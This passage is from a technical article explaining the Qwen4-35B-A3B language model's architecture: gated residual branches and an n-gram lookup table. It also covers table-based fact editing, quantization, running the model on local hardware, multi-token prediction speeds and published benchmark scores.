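Here *nᵢ* is branch *i* after rescaling, and *gᵢ* is a list of 2,048 read gates between 0 and 1, which multiply the branch number by number. The stage turns the input into the output *y*. The write strength *sᵢ* is a single number between 0 and 2 for the whole branch. With invented values for one of the 2,048 positions, the calculation could look like this:

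| | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 3 | Branch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value after rescaling | 2.0 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| Read gate | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Contribution | 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Write strength | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Added if *y* is 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 1.44 | 0.8 |

The stage's input at this position is 0.55, the average of the contributions. Branch 1 supplies most of that input but barely changes afterwards, so later stages can still read its original value.

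The gates depend on the current token. To compute them, the model joins the four rescaled branches into 8,192 numbers, reduces these to 256 and expands the result to 8,192 gates. The reduction to 256 numbers creates a bottleneck with a rank of 256, an eighth of the branch width. SemiAnalysis lists a rank of 320 for the preview model, also an eighth of that model's width of 2,560. The two tables used to reduce and expand the numbers need about 4.2 million parameters together, while a single 8,192 × 8,192 table would need about 67 million. The bottleneck also limits how independently the gates can vary, since all 8,192 derive from the same 256 numbers.

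The gates add about 0.34 billion parameters across 80 stages, and every token uses all of them. This nearly matches the 0.35 billion that the earlier estimate of Qwen4's active parameters left for the model's new parts.

### How each branch takes up the lookup

The table feeds into the second layer, just before its first stage. Wu (2026), in *Delta N-gram*, sets out the equations for the preview model. The joined vector from the table gives one value *v*, which all four branches share, and a separate key *kᵢ* for each branch. The gate compares that key with the branch itself:

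gate *i* = σ(*f*(*kᵢ·zᵢ* ÷ √*d*))

Here *zᵢ* is branch *i* after the first layer, and *d* is the branch width. Both vectors have a standard size. The function *f* takes the square root of the score's magnitude and keeps its sign, and the sigmoid σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Branch *i* then receives *v* multiplied by the branch's gate.

The gate is 0.5 when the key and branch are perpendicular. At a width of 2,048, a cosine of just 0.1 between them raises it to 0.89, and a cosine of −0.1 lowers it to 0.11. A branch that already reflects a text about American cities could therefore take up most of the *New York City* lookup while another takes up little. An irrelevant lookup isn't necessarily blocked, because the gate closes only when the key points away from the branch.

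A short convolution also blends in the gated lookups from three, six and nine tokens earlier. Each lookup covers up to three tokens, so together the four cover twelve. In DeepSeek's tests of its similar design, removing the convolution did little harm, while removing the context-dependent gate or the separate treatment of each branch raised the training loss much more. (Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.)

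The first layer has to finish before these gates can work, which is one reason to put the lookup in the second layer. Cheng and colleagues found that a single table worked best there and that results worsened in deeper layers. The Qwen team's models, by contrast, scored about equally well with the table in early, middle or late layers, though the second layer had the highest average, at 47.9% compared with 45.4% without a table. Spreading the table over two layers brought no consistent gain. Putting the lookup in the second layer also gives the software time to fetch the rows from slower memory while the first layer runs.

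### From hyper-connections to the gated residual

The four branches derive from hyper-connections, a 2024 design that also keeps several parallel vectors. Learned weights determine how each stage reads from and writes to these vectors. Another table mixes the branches with one another after each stage, and with four branches it has 4 × 4 numbers.

Repeated mixing can make a model unstable. If each mixing step enlarged the branches by 5%, 80 steps would enlarge them about 50-fold. DeepSeek's 2025 version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires every number in the mixing table to be zero or positive and every row and column to add up to 1. Mixing can then redistribute content among the branches without changing their total.

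The Qwen team compared the designs in models with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, which it trained on 560 billion tokens:

| Design | Training loss | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual | 1.617 | 50.9% |
| mHC, same weights for every token | 1.596 | 52.5% |
| mHC, weights that depend on the token | 1.594 | 54.5% |
| Gated residual | 1.590 | 54.7% |

Most of the reduction in loss came from having four branches. Making the weights depend on the token barely lowered the loss further but raised the average test score by two points, so the loss alone understates its benefit.

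The gated residual's lead over token-dependent mHC is too small to show that it produces a better model, but it is more efficient. The team found that mixing added little once each of the 2,048 numbers had its own read gate, so it dropped the mixing table. This eliminates one pass over all four branches at each stage, reducing memory traffic, which is the main overhead of a wider residual. Dropping the table also removes the part of hyper-connections that needed a constraint. In a separate test at four times the best learning rate, the team's previous architecture had frequent loss spikes while the new one remained stable, and much of that difference came from the read gate.

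Without mixing, each branch is a plain sum of earlier outputs, so the team could calculate how much of a stage's input came from each earlier stage. In a 20-layer model with the gated residual, the first layer's Gated DeltaNet output supplied 13.8% of the input to attention in the sixteenth layer, compared with 2.0% in an otherwise identical model with an ordinary residual. In each of five trained models, one branch carried most such long-distance connections, and the other three mainly linked nearby layers. These long connections often led to attention layers, which suggests that attention uses early information that the layers in between would otherwise dilute.

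To reduce memory traffic, the team also tried reading only the two branches with the highest gates. Scores after pretraining hardly changed, but quality clearly fell after the later training that turns the model into an assistant, so the team kept all four branches. It also found that it could store their contents in 8 bits instead of 16 with almost no loss. Deutscher reports that Qwen4-Max has four gated channels too, so Alibaba evidently considers the design suitable for its largest model.

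### DeepSeek's Engram experiments

DeepSeek's Engram paper, published in January 2026, starts from the observation that ordinary language models spend several layers working out what a familiar phrase means. It cites an earlier analysis of a model reading *Diana, Princess of Wales*. At the last token, the first layers represented only the country Wales, the fourth represented the title of princess, and the sixth represented Diana herself. A lookup can supply the meaning of the whole phrase in an early layer.

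Cheng and colleagues tested this idea by comparing two models. One had 72 routed experts in each layer. The other had 55, with a table of 5.7 billion parameters replacing the other 17. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters in total, used 3.8 billion per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order.

The model with the table scored higher on every benchmark in the main comparison. It gained 3.0 points on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, and 4.0 on a Chinese counterpart. The largest of these gains, 5.0 points, was on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, rather than on a knowledge test. The model gained only 1.9 points on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA, which both test factual recall.

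The paper's explanation is that the table frees early layers for other work. In the model with the table, the fifth layer produced vectors most like those from about the twelfth layer of the model without it. Recall from long texts also improved. When both models had the same training loss, the one with the table found several planted facts in 32K-token texts in 97.0% of cases, compared with 84.2% for the other. Attention may have more capacity for distant tokens if it doesn't have to piece together local phrases.

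In smaller models, the best split gave the table 20–25% of the parameters that a token doesn't use. Loss was slightly higher with no table, and also with a much larger table that took parameters from the experts. DeepSeek also kept 55 experts and enlarged the table to 18.5 billion parameters, nearly the size of Qwen4's. Most scores rose again, but scores on the coding tests HumanEval and MBPP fell by 2.4 and 2.0 points.

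The Qwen team's tests support a weaker conclusion. When the team replaced experts with table rows at equal size, the loss was also lowest with 25% of the parameters in the table, but benchmark scores didn't clearly improve. The length of training may explain the difference. DeepSeek trained on about 69 tokens per active parameter and the Qwen team on 300, so Qwen's experts had more time to learn what a table would otherwise supply.

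Qwen4's table is therefore easier to justify as an addition to the experts than as a replacement for some of them. It needs almost no extra computation, and an operator can keep it in cheaper memory. When the Qwen team added tables of different sizes to a fixed set of experts, all of them improved most scores. Qwen4's has about 40 rows per hash for each vocabulary entry, which is between the first two sizes in the table below:

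| Rows per hash, relative to the vocabulary | Training loss | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) | C-Eval (Chinese exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.585 | 59.2% | 32.5% | 66.9% |
| 20 times | 1.553 | 65.1% | 37.4% | 71.8% |
| 50 times | 1.541 | 64.0% | 37.3% | 72.1% |
| 200 times | 1.526 | 63.0% | 35.3% | 74.9% |

### Switching the table off

DeepSeek also switched the table off in a trained model. The earlier figures for recall, reading and algorithmic reasoning come from this test, which covered six kinds of task. Kellogg calculates how much of its score the model lost on the benchmarks of each kind:

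| Kind of task | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 56% | 71% |
| Mathematics and other step-by-step problems | 33% | 64% |
| Programming | 24% | 42% |
| Reasoning that draws on knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| Common sense | 15% | 19% |
| Understanding a given text | 7% | 19% |

Reading comprehension suffered least, which makes sense because the answers are in the text and attention can retrieve them. The large drop in factual recall shows that this model relied heavily on its table for facts. But the test can't show how well the model would have recalled facts if it had been trained without a table, because the other layers didn't need to store what the table already supplied. Blocking the table's output also gives those layers inputs that never occurred in training. Cheng and colleagues warn about this mismatch and base their conclusions mainly on recall and reading,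 where they consider the results clearest.

A comparison with the model that trained without a table shows how much this matters. The paper doesn't specify which model the switch-off test used. The middle column assumes it was the 26.7-billion-parameter one and applies the published losses to its scores:

| Test | With the table | Table switched off (estimated) | Trained without a table |
|---|---|---|---|
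| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 50.7 | 15 | 48.8 |
| MATH | 30.7 | 11 | 28.3 |
| GSM8K | 60.6 | 38 | 58.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 55.9 | 37 | 50.9 |
| C3 (reading) | 63.6 | 59 | 60.1 |

A model of the same size without a table recalled nearly as many facts as the one that had it. Most of the drop in recall when the table was switched off therefore occurred because the trained model relied on the table for facts it could have learned to recall without one.

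### Does the table separate knowledge from reasoning?

Kellogg presents Qwen4's table as a step towards a "cognitive core", the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's term for a small model that reasons well and keeps obscure knowledge elsewhere. If the table separated knowledge from reasoning cleanly, switching it off would remove facts but leave the model's reasoning intact. DeepSeek's model, however, lost 64% of its score on MATH and up to 42% on code when its table was switched off.

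Kellogg suggests that the table may hold procedural knowledge, such as when to use a formula. This is plausible because mathematical text and code contain many fixed phrases. Language may account for part of the loss. The model lost 38% of its score on GSM8K but 56% on MGSM, which translates some of the same problems into ten languages. The additional loss probably comes from understanding or writing the other languages, since the mathematics is the same. The missing lookups may also have disrupted the early layers, causing errors that accumulated over long calculations. Switching off the whole table at once can't separate these explanations.

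The Qwen team's size tests offer some support for a looser division of labour, in which additional table rows help more with knowledge than with reasoning. A small table helped with mathematics and larger ones didn't help further, while scores on Chinese exams rose with each increase in size. But the exams also require reasoning, and the team reported one model of each size, so the smaller differences could be chance.

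### Changing facts through the table

If facts depend on particular rows, a developer might correct them without retraining the rest of the model. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei et al., 2026) tested this on LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with a similar table. To change a person's employer, for example, the method has the model word the fact in several ways, since different wordings can lead to different rows. It then finds the change in the lookup vector that makes the model predict the new employer, and divides that change among the rows that all the wordings use.

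The method penalises changes to rows for short or common n-grams, because many unrelated sentences use them too. Suppose one bigram row and one trigram row together have to change the vector by 1, and the penalty is 1 for the bigram and 0.1 for the trigram. The method minimises

(*u* + *w* − 1)² + *u*² + 0.1*w*²

where *u* is the change to the bigram row and *w* the change to the trigram row. The solution is about 0.08 for *u* and 0.83 for *w*. The rarer phrase takes ten times as much of the change, and the total falls slightly short of the target.

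After 2,000 table edits using a standard set of false facts, the model gave the new answer to 99.5% of the edited prompts and 97.0% of rephrased versions. A method that edits experts scored 99.1% and 67.1%. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 86.8% to only 85.2% with table edits, but to 63.5% with expert edits. The model could also use the new facts in chains of reasoning, and when it reasoned step by step, its accuracy on such questions was almost three times that of the best alternative. After 5,000 edits, it kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks.

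This is good evidence that a table can carry a correction, at least for facts with a short, recognisable subject. It doesn't show that the original fact was in the table, because a strong enough change to the second layer's input could override knowledge still stored in later layers.

In a harder task, Wu taught Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, including Northern Sami and Navajo. Each language had 5,000 training examples, and the test words did not appear in training. In one version of the model, Wu updated only the table rows that the examples used, 0.21% of the table in all. Two other versions used LoRA, a common method that trains small additional matrices throughout the model. Wu trained one with a single LoRA for all the languages, and the other with a new LoRA for each language, which was then merged into the weights.

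| After all seven languages | Table only | One continuing LoRA | New LoRA each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's vectors for general mathematics | 26% | 97% | 64% |
| Mathematics problems solved, of 128 (71 before) | 68 | 32 | 94 |
| Accuracy on the new languages | 56.9% | 65.8% | 69.0% |

Updating the table disturbed the rest of the model least, but the model also learned less. Right after training on Northern Sami, the table version inflected 13 of 64 test words correctly, against 31 or 32 with LoRA. This would fit the table storing local patterns while other layers apply rules to new words, but the LoRA versions also had far more parameters to train, which could explain the result just as well. Much of the change in the mathematics scores came from whether the software could read the final answer, so the score of 94 doesn't mean that training on Navajo improved the model's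 algebra. Wu used one order of languages and one training run per method.

Later languages also overwrote table rows that earlier ones used, so by one measure of forgetting, the table version lost as much of the earlier languages as the continuing LoRA did. Some of this overlap came from hash collisions or shared phrases, but the formatting around each example was a major source. In *Delta N-gram*, Wu used a different method of writing to the table and traced over 98% of the second-layer change on mathematics inputs to eight formatting rows. Resetting those rows removed that change, but it also removed a small improvement in how well the model predicted the mathematics text.

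## Running the model on local hardware

At 16 bits per number, Qwen4-35B-A3B takes up 106 GiB, more than three times the memory of an RTX 5090. People can still run it at home because quantization shrinks the weights, and because the n-gram table, which holds more than a third of the parameters, doesn't have to be on the graphics card.

### How quantization works

Quantization replaces each weight with a small whole number and gives each group of weights a shared scale. Suppose a group contains 0.42, −0.11, 0.27 and −0.70. With 4 bits, the whole numbers can run from −7 to 7, so the software sets the scale to 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.1, divides each weight by it and rounds the result. With 2 bits, the whole numbers can only be −1, 0 and 1, so the scale is 0.7.

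| Original weight | 0.42 | −0.11 | 0.27 | −0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored in 4 bits | 4 | −1 | 3 | −7 |
| Recovered from 4 bits | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Stored in 2 bits | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Recovered from 2 bits | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |

One unusually large weight can make the rest of its group less precise. If this group also contained a weight of 7.0, the 4-bit scale would be 1, and the first three weights would all round to zero. Formats therefore use small groups, often of 32 weights. Storing a 16-bit scale for each group raises the average size of a 4-bit format to (32 × 4 + 16) ÷ 32 = 4.5 bits per weight. At that rate, the n-gram table's 20.5 billion numbers take up about 11.5 GB, matching the size of the table file in Unsloth's 4-bit versions.

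### File sizes

The first three sizes below come from SGLang's instructions for the model, as reported by 박정환. The others come from Unsloth's guide and exclude the n-gram table, which stays on disk. NVFP4 is NVIDIA's 4-bit format. A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB.

| Version | Size | N-gram table |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 106 GiB | included |
| FP8 | 56 GiB | included |
| NVFP4 | 44 GiB | included |
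| Unsloth, 8-bit | 40.5 GB | on disk |
| Unsloth, 6-bit | 29.2–30.5 GB | on disk |
| Unsloth, 5-bit | 25.9–27.8 GB | on disk |
| Unsloth, 4-bit | 20.5–24.7 GB | on disk |
| Unsloth, 3-bit | 17.2–19.4 GB | on disk |
| Unsloth, 2-bit | 11.9–16.1 GB | on disk |
| Unsloth, 1-bit | 9.8–10.8 GB | on disk |

The names of the quantized versions are only a rough guide to their bits per weight. The NVFP4 version is much larger than a quarter of the size of the BF16 one, probably because only the experts shrink to 4 bits. A version by the hobbyist Tech2wild has 4-bit experts, an 8-bit table and 16 bits for everything else, and takes up about 46 GB (43 GiB). Unsloth's smallest "1-bit" file averages about 2.1 bits per parameter.

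Smaller Unsloth versions save less disk space than their names suggest. InsiderLLM found the same 11.52 GB table file in every version, from the smallest 1-bit to the largest 4-bit.

### Quality loss

Developers often measure the damage from quantization by top-1 agreement, which is how often the quantized model and the original consider the same next token most likely. KL divergence compares all the probabilities instead. At each position, it adds up *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over the vocabulary, where *p* is the original model's probability for a token and *q* is the quantized model's. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical, and 0.02 if the original gives two tokens 0.6 and 0.4 and the quantized model gives each 0.5. Task scores take longer to collect but are closer to what users care about.

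| Model and version | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-35B-A3B, Unsloth's UD-IQ4_XS (4-bit) | Top-1 agreement with BF16 (probably) | 95.2% |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B, Tech2wild's 4-bit experts | Top-1 agreement with FP8 | 92.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Q4_K_M (4-bit) | Terminal-Bench 2.1, agentic coding | Matches BF16 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, UD-IQ1_S (1-bit) | Top-1 agreement with BF16 | About 72% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, UD-IQ1_S (1-bit) | GPQA Diamond, science questions | About chance |

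The first figure comes from Aleinikov (2026). *Qwen 4 (Qwen4-35B-A3B)* calls it reasoning accuracy, but it is more likely top-1 agreement, the measure Unsloth generally reports. RigBase lists the second figure, along with a test of how well Tech2wild's version predicts six fixed texts. Tech2wild's version did slightly better than Qwen's FP8 edition (an average loss of 0.979 against 0.987), but six texts are too few to draw a conclusion from so small a difference.

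The task scores come from *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (Migdał, 2026), which also found that longer reasoning made the 1-bit model worse. A model that agrees with the original on 72% of tokens can still lose nearly all its ability to answer hard questions, because many tokens in any text are easy to predict and even a badly damaged model gets them right.

The two models' answers can still diverge when their single-token agreement is high. At 95.2% agreement, only about one in five 32-token passages would match throughout if disagreements fell at random. Many of the differences would be harmless, such as *big* for *large*. Unsloth therefore considers the single-token measure a poor guide to real use and now also compares 32-token continuations of 300 prompts.

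For serious work with Qwen4, 4 bits looks like a sensible minimum, though this relies partly on results from a dense model, and a mixture of experts may tolerate rounding differently. The evidence at 2 bits is thin. Unsloth reports that its 2-bit Qwen3.8-27B wrote a working web program with one small bug, a task an earlier version had failed.

### Keeping the n-gram table off the card

The software can identify which rows of the n-gram table it needs as soon as it has the tokens, and the model doesn't use them until the second layer. On the RTX 3090, InsiderLLM's 4-bit version took about 8 milliseconds per token, or roughly 0.2 milliseconds per layer. A good solid-state drive (SSD) completes a small read in about 0.1 milliseconds and can handle many reads at once, so it can deliver the sixteen rows while the first layer runs.

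This fits InsiderLLM's measurements, in which generation slowed by only about 2%. Prompt processing slowed by 22%, from 4,614 to 3,585 tokens per second, because a batch of 512 prompt tokens needs up to 8,192 rows at once.

When main memory is short, keeping the table on the drive can be faster. InsiderLLM also ran the model on a 12 GB RTX 3060 in a computer with 32 GB of main memory, which had to hold the experts of 24 layers. With the table on the drive, the model reached 24.7 tokens per second. In an exploratory run with the table in main memory, generation started at 7.1 tokens per second and never reached that speed.

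Forcing the table onto the graphics card was the slowest option, cutting a 1-bit version on the RTX 3090 from 138.8 to 2.25 tokens per second. Graphics memory is much faster than main memory, so the cause is probably how llama.cpp, the program used in the test, handles the table. By default, llama.cpp reads it from disk as needed. Unsloth's desktop program keeps it in main memory if there is room.

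### A memory budget for 24 GB and 32 GB

Unsloth suggests starting with UD-IQ4_XS on a 24 GB device, or with a 3-bit version and a short context on an 18 GB one. InsiderLLM found that the larger UD-Q4_K_M also fits on a 24 GB card, where memory use peaked at 22.5 GiB with a context limit of 32,768 tokens. Each additional token needs about 20.6 KiB of cache, by the earlier estimate.

The middle column assumes that UD-IQ4_XS is the 20.5 GB file in Unsloth's 4-bit range, which would save 2.9 GiB.

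| | UD-Q4_K_M, 24 GB card | UD-IQ4_XS, 24 GB card | UD-Q4_K_M, 32 GB card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak with 32,768 tokens | 22.5 GiB | 19.6 GiB (estimated) | 22.5 GiB |
| Reserve for the screen and other programs | 0.5 GiB | 0.5 GiB | 0.5 GiB |
| Left for more context | 1.0 GiB | 3.9 GiB | 9.0 GiB |
| Total context in tokens | 84,000 | 231,000 | 490,000 |

These totals are upper limits, because temporary working data can also grow as the text gets longer. If memory use rose as fast as in the Apple M1 Max measurements described earlier, the total in the first column would be about 46,000 tokens. A Mac with 24 GB has less room than a 24 GB card, since the operating system and other programs share the same memory.

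박정환 describes a much more conservative recipe for the RTX 5090. It runs a third-party NVFP4 version in SGLang, moves the n-gram table to main memory, where it needs about 25 GiB, and limits the cache to 32,768 tokens. An 8-bit table takes up 19 GiB, so about 25 GiB of the model would remain on the card. That would leave 7 GiB free, and the cache for 32,768 tokens needs only 0.65 GiB. The limit probably leaves room for SGLang's copies of the Gated DeltaNet states and for working data, and a user may be able to raise it.

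### Multi-token prediction: draft and check

A model normally needs one full pass through its layers for every token it generates. With multi-token prediction (MTP), an added module drafts several tokens, and the main model can check them all in a single pass. According to the vLLM project (2026), which develops software for serving models, this preserves the main model's output behaviour.

Suppose the text so far is *Maria was born in New* and the module drafts *York*, *City* and a full stop. The main model predicts the same first two tokens, but then a comma. The software keeps *York City* and replaces the full stop with the comma, which the main model has already computed, so one pass produces three tokens.

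Let the module draft *k* tokens, and let the main model accept each with probability *p* if it accepted the ones before. The first draft adds *p* tokens on average, the second *p*², and so on, because a draft counts only if all the earlier ones were right. The main model always adds one token of its own, so the expected number per pass is:

1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ᵏ = (1 − *p*ᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − *p*)

On a pair of RTX 3090 cards, RigBase lists 1.89 tokens per pass for code with one draft, so *p* was 0.89. With three drafts, the formula gives (1 − 0.89⁴) ÷ (1 − 0.89) = 3.39. On other hardware, chingyen (2026), in *繁體中文跑 Qwen4，MTP 別照官方設 3*, measured only about 2.8 for code with three drafts. The prompts differed, but later guesses may also be less reliable because they build on earlier ones. Prose is harder to predict than code. RigBase lists 1.66 tokens per pass for prose with one draft, and chingyen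 measured about 1.9 in Chinese with three.

Speed rises less than the number of tokens per pass. On an RTX PRO 6000, drafting three tokens at a time sped up code generation by 48% but Chinese prose by only 3%. Dividing the tokens per pass by the speedup shows that each pass took nearly 1.9 times as long as an ordinary one. Most of the delay probably comes from the mixture of experts. The main model processes four tokens together, and if the router picked each token's experts independently, the four would use about 30 experts in each layer instead of eight. That would raise the parameters read per pass from 3.8 billion to about 6.6 billion, or 1.7 times as many, before counting the work of drafting.

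Drafting also leaves less memory for the cache. On an L40S, a data-centre card with 48 GB, chingyen's cache had room for 251,845 tokens without drafting, 118,284 with one draft and 59,971 with three. With eight simultaneous requests, three drafts cut total output from 451 to 211 tokens per second, because the card could then generate for only three requests at a time. Qwen's example settings for vLLM use three drafts, but chingyen recommends one for prose and none for a 48 GB card shared by eight or more users.

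### Measured speeds

The table gives tokens per second for a single request unless otherwise noted. The H200 figures come from oaoage, the RTX PRO 6000 and L40S figures from chingyen, the dual RTX 3090 figures from RigBase, and the figures for single consumer cards from InsiderLLM. Local Model Watch's *Qwen4-35B-A3BマルチモーダルMoEモデル公開、GGUFやvLLMに対応* (2026) gives the conditions of the Apple test.

| Hardware | Version and software | Without drafting | With drafting |
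|---|---|---|---|
| One H200 | vLLM | not given | About 330; about 2,660 in total for 64 requests |
| RTX PRO 6000, 96 GB | FP8, vLLM | 168 | 201 for Chinese prose, 249 for code |
| L40S, 48 GB | FP8, vLLM | 96 | 115 for Chinese prose, 158 for code |
| Two RTX 3090, 48 GB | 4-bit experts, vLLM | 119 | 173 |
| RTX 3090, 24 GB | 4-bit, llama.cpp | 127 | 2–18% slower |
| RTX 3060, 12 GB | 4-bit, llama.cpp, some experts in main memory | 34 | not tested |
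| Apple M5 | 4-bit, llama.cpp, three drafts | not given | 22% faster |

The rows aren't a fair comparison of the hardware, because the prompts, formats and programs differ. The chingyen results come from one run per setting, with reasoning switched off and 512 tokens of output. Aleinikov gives 60–77 tokens per second on an Apple M4 Pro but did not run any tests himself.

Software clearly affects the results. Drafting sped up the two RTX 3090 cards by 45% in vLLM but slowed the single one in llama.cpp. The single card's memory could also support a higher speed. It can deliver about 936 GB per second, and the active parameters would take up 3.8 GB even at 8 bits each, so reading them at that rate would allow about 246 tokens per second, nearly twice the measured speed.

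The H200 could evidently exceed its total for 64 requests, too. The RTX PRO 6000, whose memory is less than half as fast, reached 3,028 tokens per second for the same number of requests with one draft per pass.

A separate drafting model can be faster than the built-in module on predictable text. RigBase lists one, DFlash2, that drafts seven tokens at a time. On the same two-RTX 3090 setup, it reached 330 tokens per second for code, compared with 187 for MTP with one draft, but was 5% slower for prose. It needs a modified copy of vLLM, and its developer has not stated a licence.

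For very long texts, the best measurement is chingyen's test of a million tokens of Python code on the RTX PRO 6000. The first answer began after 58.2 seconds, and the model then wrote 164.8 tokens per second, barely slower than with a short prompt. The answer to a second question about the same text began after 0.67 seconds, because the software reused the cache. The model also found a line hidden 60% of the way through the text at all six lengths tested, from 8K tokens to a million, although finding one distinctive line is an easy test.

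### Reasoning effort

The four reasoning-effort settings are *xhigh*, *high*, *low* and *off*. Unsloth's guide recommends *xhigh* for complex tasks where quality matters most, *high* (the default) for common tasks and *low* for quick replies. Even with reasoning on, the model may skip it if a task looks simple. The recommended temperature, which controls how readily the software picks less likely tokens, is 1.0 with reasoning and 0.7 without.

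Low effort makes each step shorter but may not finish a job sooner. According to Local Model Watch, the model card warns that extra retries can cancel the saving on agent tasks with many steps. For example, if an attempt takes four minutes at *low* and succeeds 40% of the time, repeating failed attempts from the start gives an average of 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 minutes. If an attempt at *high* takes eight minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, the average is 8 ÷ 0.9, or just under nine minutes. The gap grows if the user doesn't notice failures right away.

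High effort is less practical on a small machine, however. The model keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation by default, so long reasoning uses up context as well as time. Qwen suggests allowing 262,144 tokens for reasoning on agent tasks, which is more than the whole context in either 24 GB budget above.

### Software support in early December 2026

The main programs could run Qwen4 from the day of its release, but often only in special or unfinished versions. On 6 December, 박정환 found that vLLM supported the model only in its development code and in a dedicated Docker image, a package containing everything the program needs. SGLang also had a dedicated image, but its developers had not yet merged support into the main code. A day later, chingyen reported using a preliminary build of vLLM 0.35.0 because version 0.34.0 did not recognise the model.

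llama.cpp is the simplest way to run the model on a single computer. According to らぼまる, the Hugging Face launch post includes a one-line command that downloads and starts a 6-bit version, and the model card also lists ollama, Unsloth, mlx-vlm and LiteRT-LM as supported. Support in mlx-lm, a program for running text models on Apple computers, was still in progress as of 4 December, according to Local Model Watch.

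Several problems remained in that first week:

- In llama.cpp's server, a request that turns reasoning off through the chat template's effort setting alone fails with an error. Unsloth reproduced this on three machines and advises using the request's main effort field instead.
- The vLLM build that chingyen tested refuses to store the cache in NVFP4 on the RTX PRO 6000. The same restriction covers the RTX 5090, which belongs to the same chip generation. An 8-bit cache worked on the RTX PRO 6000.
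- Qwen supplies its own tokenizer code, which runs only if the user permits code from the model's repository. An older chat template works without it but may produce different token numbers, as Local Model Watch notes. This could affect the n-gram table, whose lookups depend on the exact tokens.

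## Benchmark results in coding, agent work and vision

Qwen published scores on twelve tests along with the weights, comparing the model with three others. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a larger model that previewed the same architecture in August, and Qwen3.8-27B is the previous generation's dense model. The American company Thinking Machines Lab released the third, Inkling 2 Mini, on 21 November.

Qwen4-35B-A3B scored higher than Flash-Next on six tests and lower on six. It beat the dense model on ten tests and Inkling 2 Mini on eleven, and it tied with Inkling 2 Mini on one. The table combines results from 智东西, 凤凰网, Unsloth's guide and 自由時報's *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026). Where these sources report only which of two models scored higher, "higher" or "lower" describes the other model's score relative to Qwen4's. A dash means they report neither a score nor a comparison.

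| Test | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen3.8-27B | Inkling 2 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 61.8 | 58.7 | lower | lower |
| NL2Repo | 51.7 | lower | — | lower |
| HealthBench Professional | 47.4 | 34.8 | — | lower |
| AutomationBench-AA | — | lower | — | lower or equal |
| VideoIndex | — | lower | — | lower |
| A chart-reading test | — | lower (probably) | — | lower or equal |
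| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 16.1 | 27.1 | lower | lower or equal |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 21.2 | higher | lower | lower or equal |
| APEX-Agents v1.1 | — | higher | — | lower or equal |
| GPQA | — | higher | — | lower or equal |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | — | higher (probably) | — | lower |

The reports don't name the twelfth test. 智东西 lists chart reading among the new model's strengths but doesn't state that the model beat Flash-Next on it. The reports name only five other wins, so the chart test is probably the sixth, which would make AA-Briefcase and the unnamed test losses.

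Press counts of Qwen4's wins over the dense model differ because they cover different numbers of tests. Le Fil IA's *Alibaba publie Qwen4-35B-A3B, modèle à poids ouverts de 35 milliards de paramètres* (2026), an AI-written summary of a MarkTechPost article, reports that Qwen4 beats the dense model on all eight tests it covers. That is consistent with ten wins out of twelve if both losses are among the other four tests. Qwen4 trails Flash-Next on five of those eight. The eight tests therefore make Qwen4 look better against the dense model, and worse against Flash-Next, than the full twelve do.

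Qwen4 leads Flash-Next by 12.6 points on HealthBench Professional and by 3.1 on DeepSWE, but trails by 11.0 on FrontierCode, its largest deficit. According to Le Fil IA, Qwen claims that the model matches Flash-Next at about a third of the size. This fairly describes how many benchmarks each model wins, but a programmer with difficult work would notice the difference between the two models.

### What the coding tests ask for

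DeepSWE measures how well a model develops software on its own. Qwen4-35B-A3B's score of 61.8 is high for a model this small. Ornith (2026), a developer of open models, reported scores of 59.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 54.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 46.2 for GLM-5.2 in its August announcement of Ornith-1.5. But Ornith didn't state which version of the test it used, and its setup may have differed from Qwen's, so these figures can't show that Qwen4 is better at programming than those models.

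NL2Repo tests whether a model can write a whole code repository from a plain-language description. The model has to plan the files and make them work together, whereas most coding tests start from an existing project.

FrontierCode tasks require changes to existing open-source projects. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which sets out the firm's methods, lists 132 tasks in version 2.0. Automated tests check each change, and a language model judges it against a list of criteria. Some checks are blocking, so failing any one of them reduces the task's score to zero. A change that fixed the reported bug but broke another feature could therefore score zero. This strict grading helps explain why the same model can score 61.8 on one coding test and 16.1 on another.

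Terminal-Bench gives the model a command line and a task, such as repairing a program that no longer compiles. Tests then check the result, with no partial credit. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks. If version 4.1 has the same number, a score of 21.2% corresponds to 14 solved tasks.

Scores from different versions of Terminal-Bench aren't comparable. *Qwen3.6-35B Beats Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a short news item, reports that the April model scored 24.6% on version 2.0, which is higher than Qwen4's score on version 4.1. Ornith reports 68.5% on version 2.1 for its own 35-billion-parameter model, which also has 3 billion active parameters.

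### Office work, medicine and science

AutomationBench-AA has 657 tasks in which the model operates business software through APIs. The model gets no credit for a task if it breaks a rule along the way. For example, if the task were to update a customer's record without contacting the customer, a correct update followed by an email to the customer would score zero.

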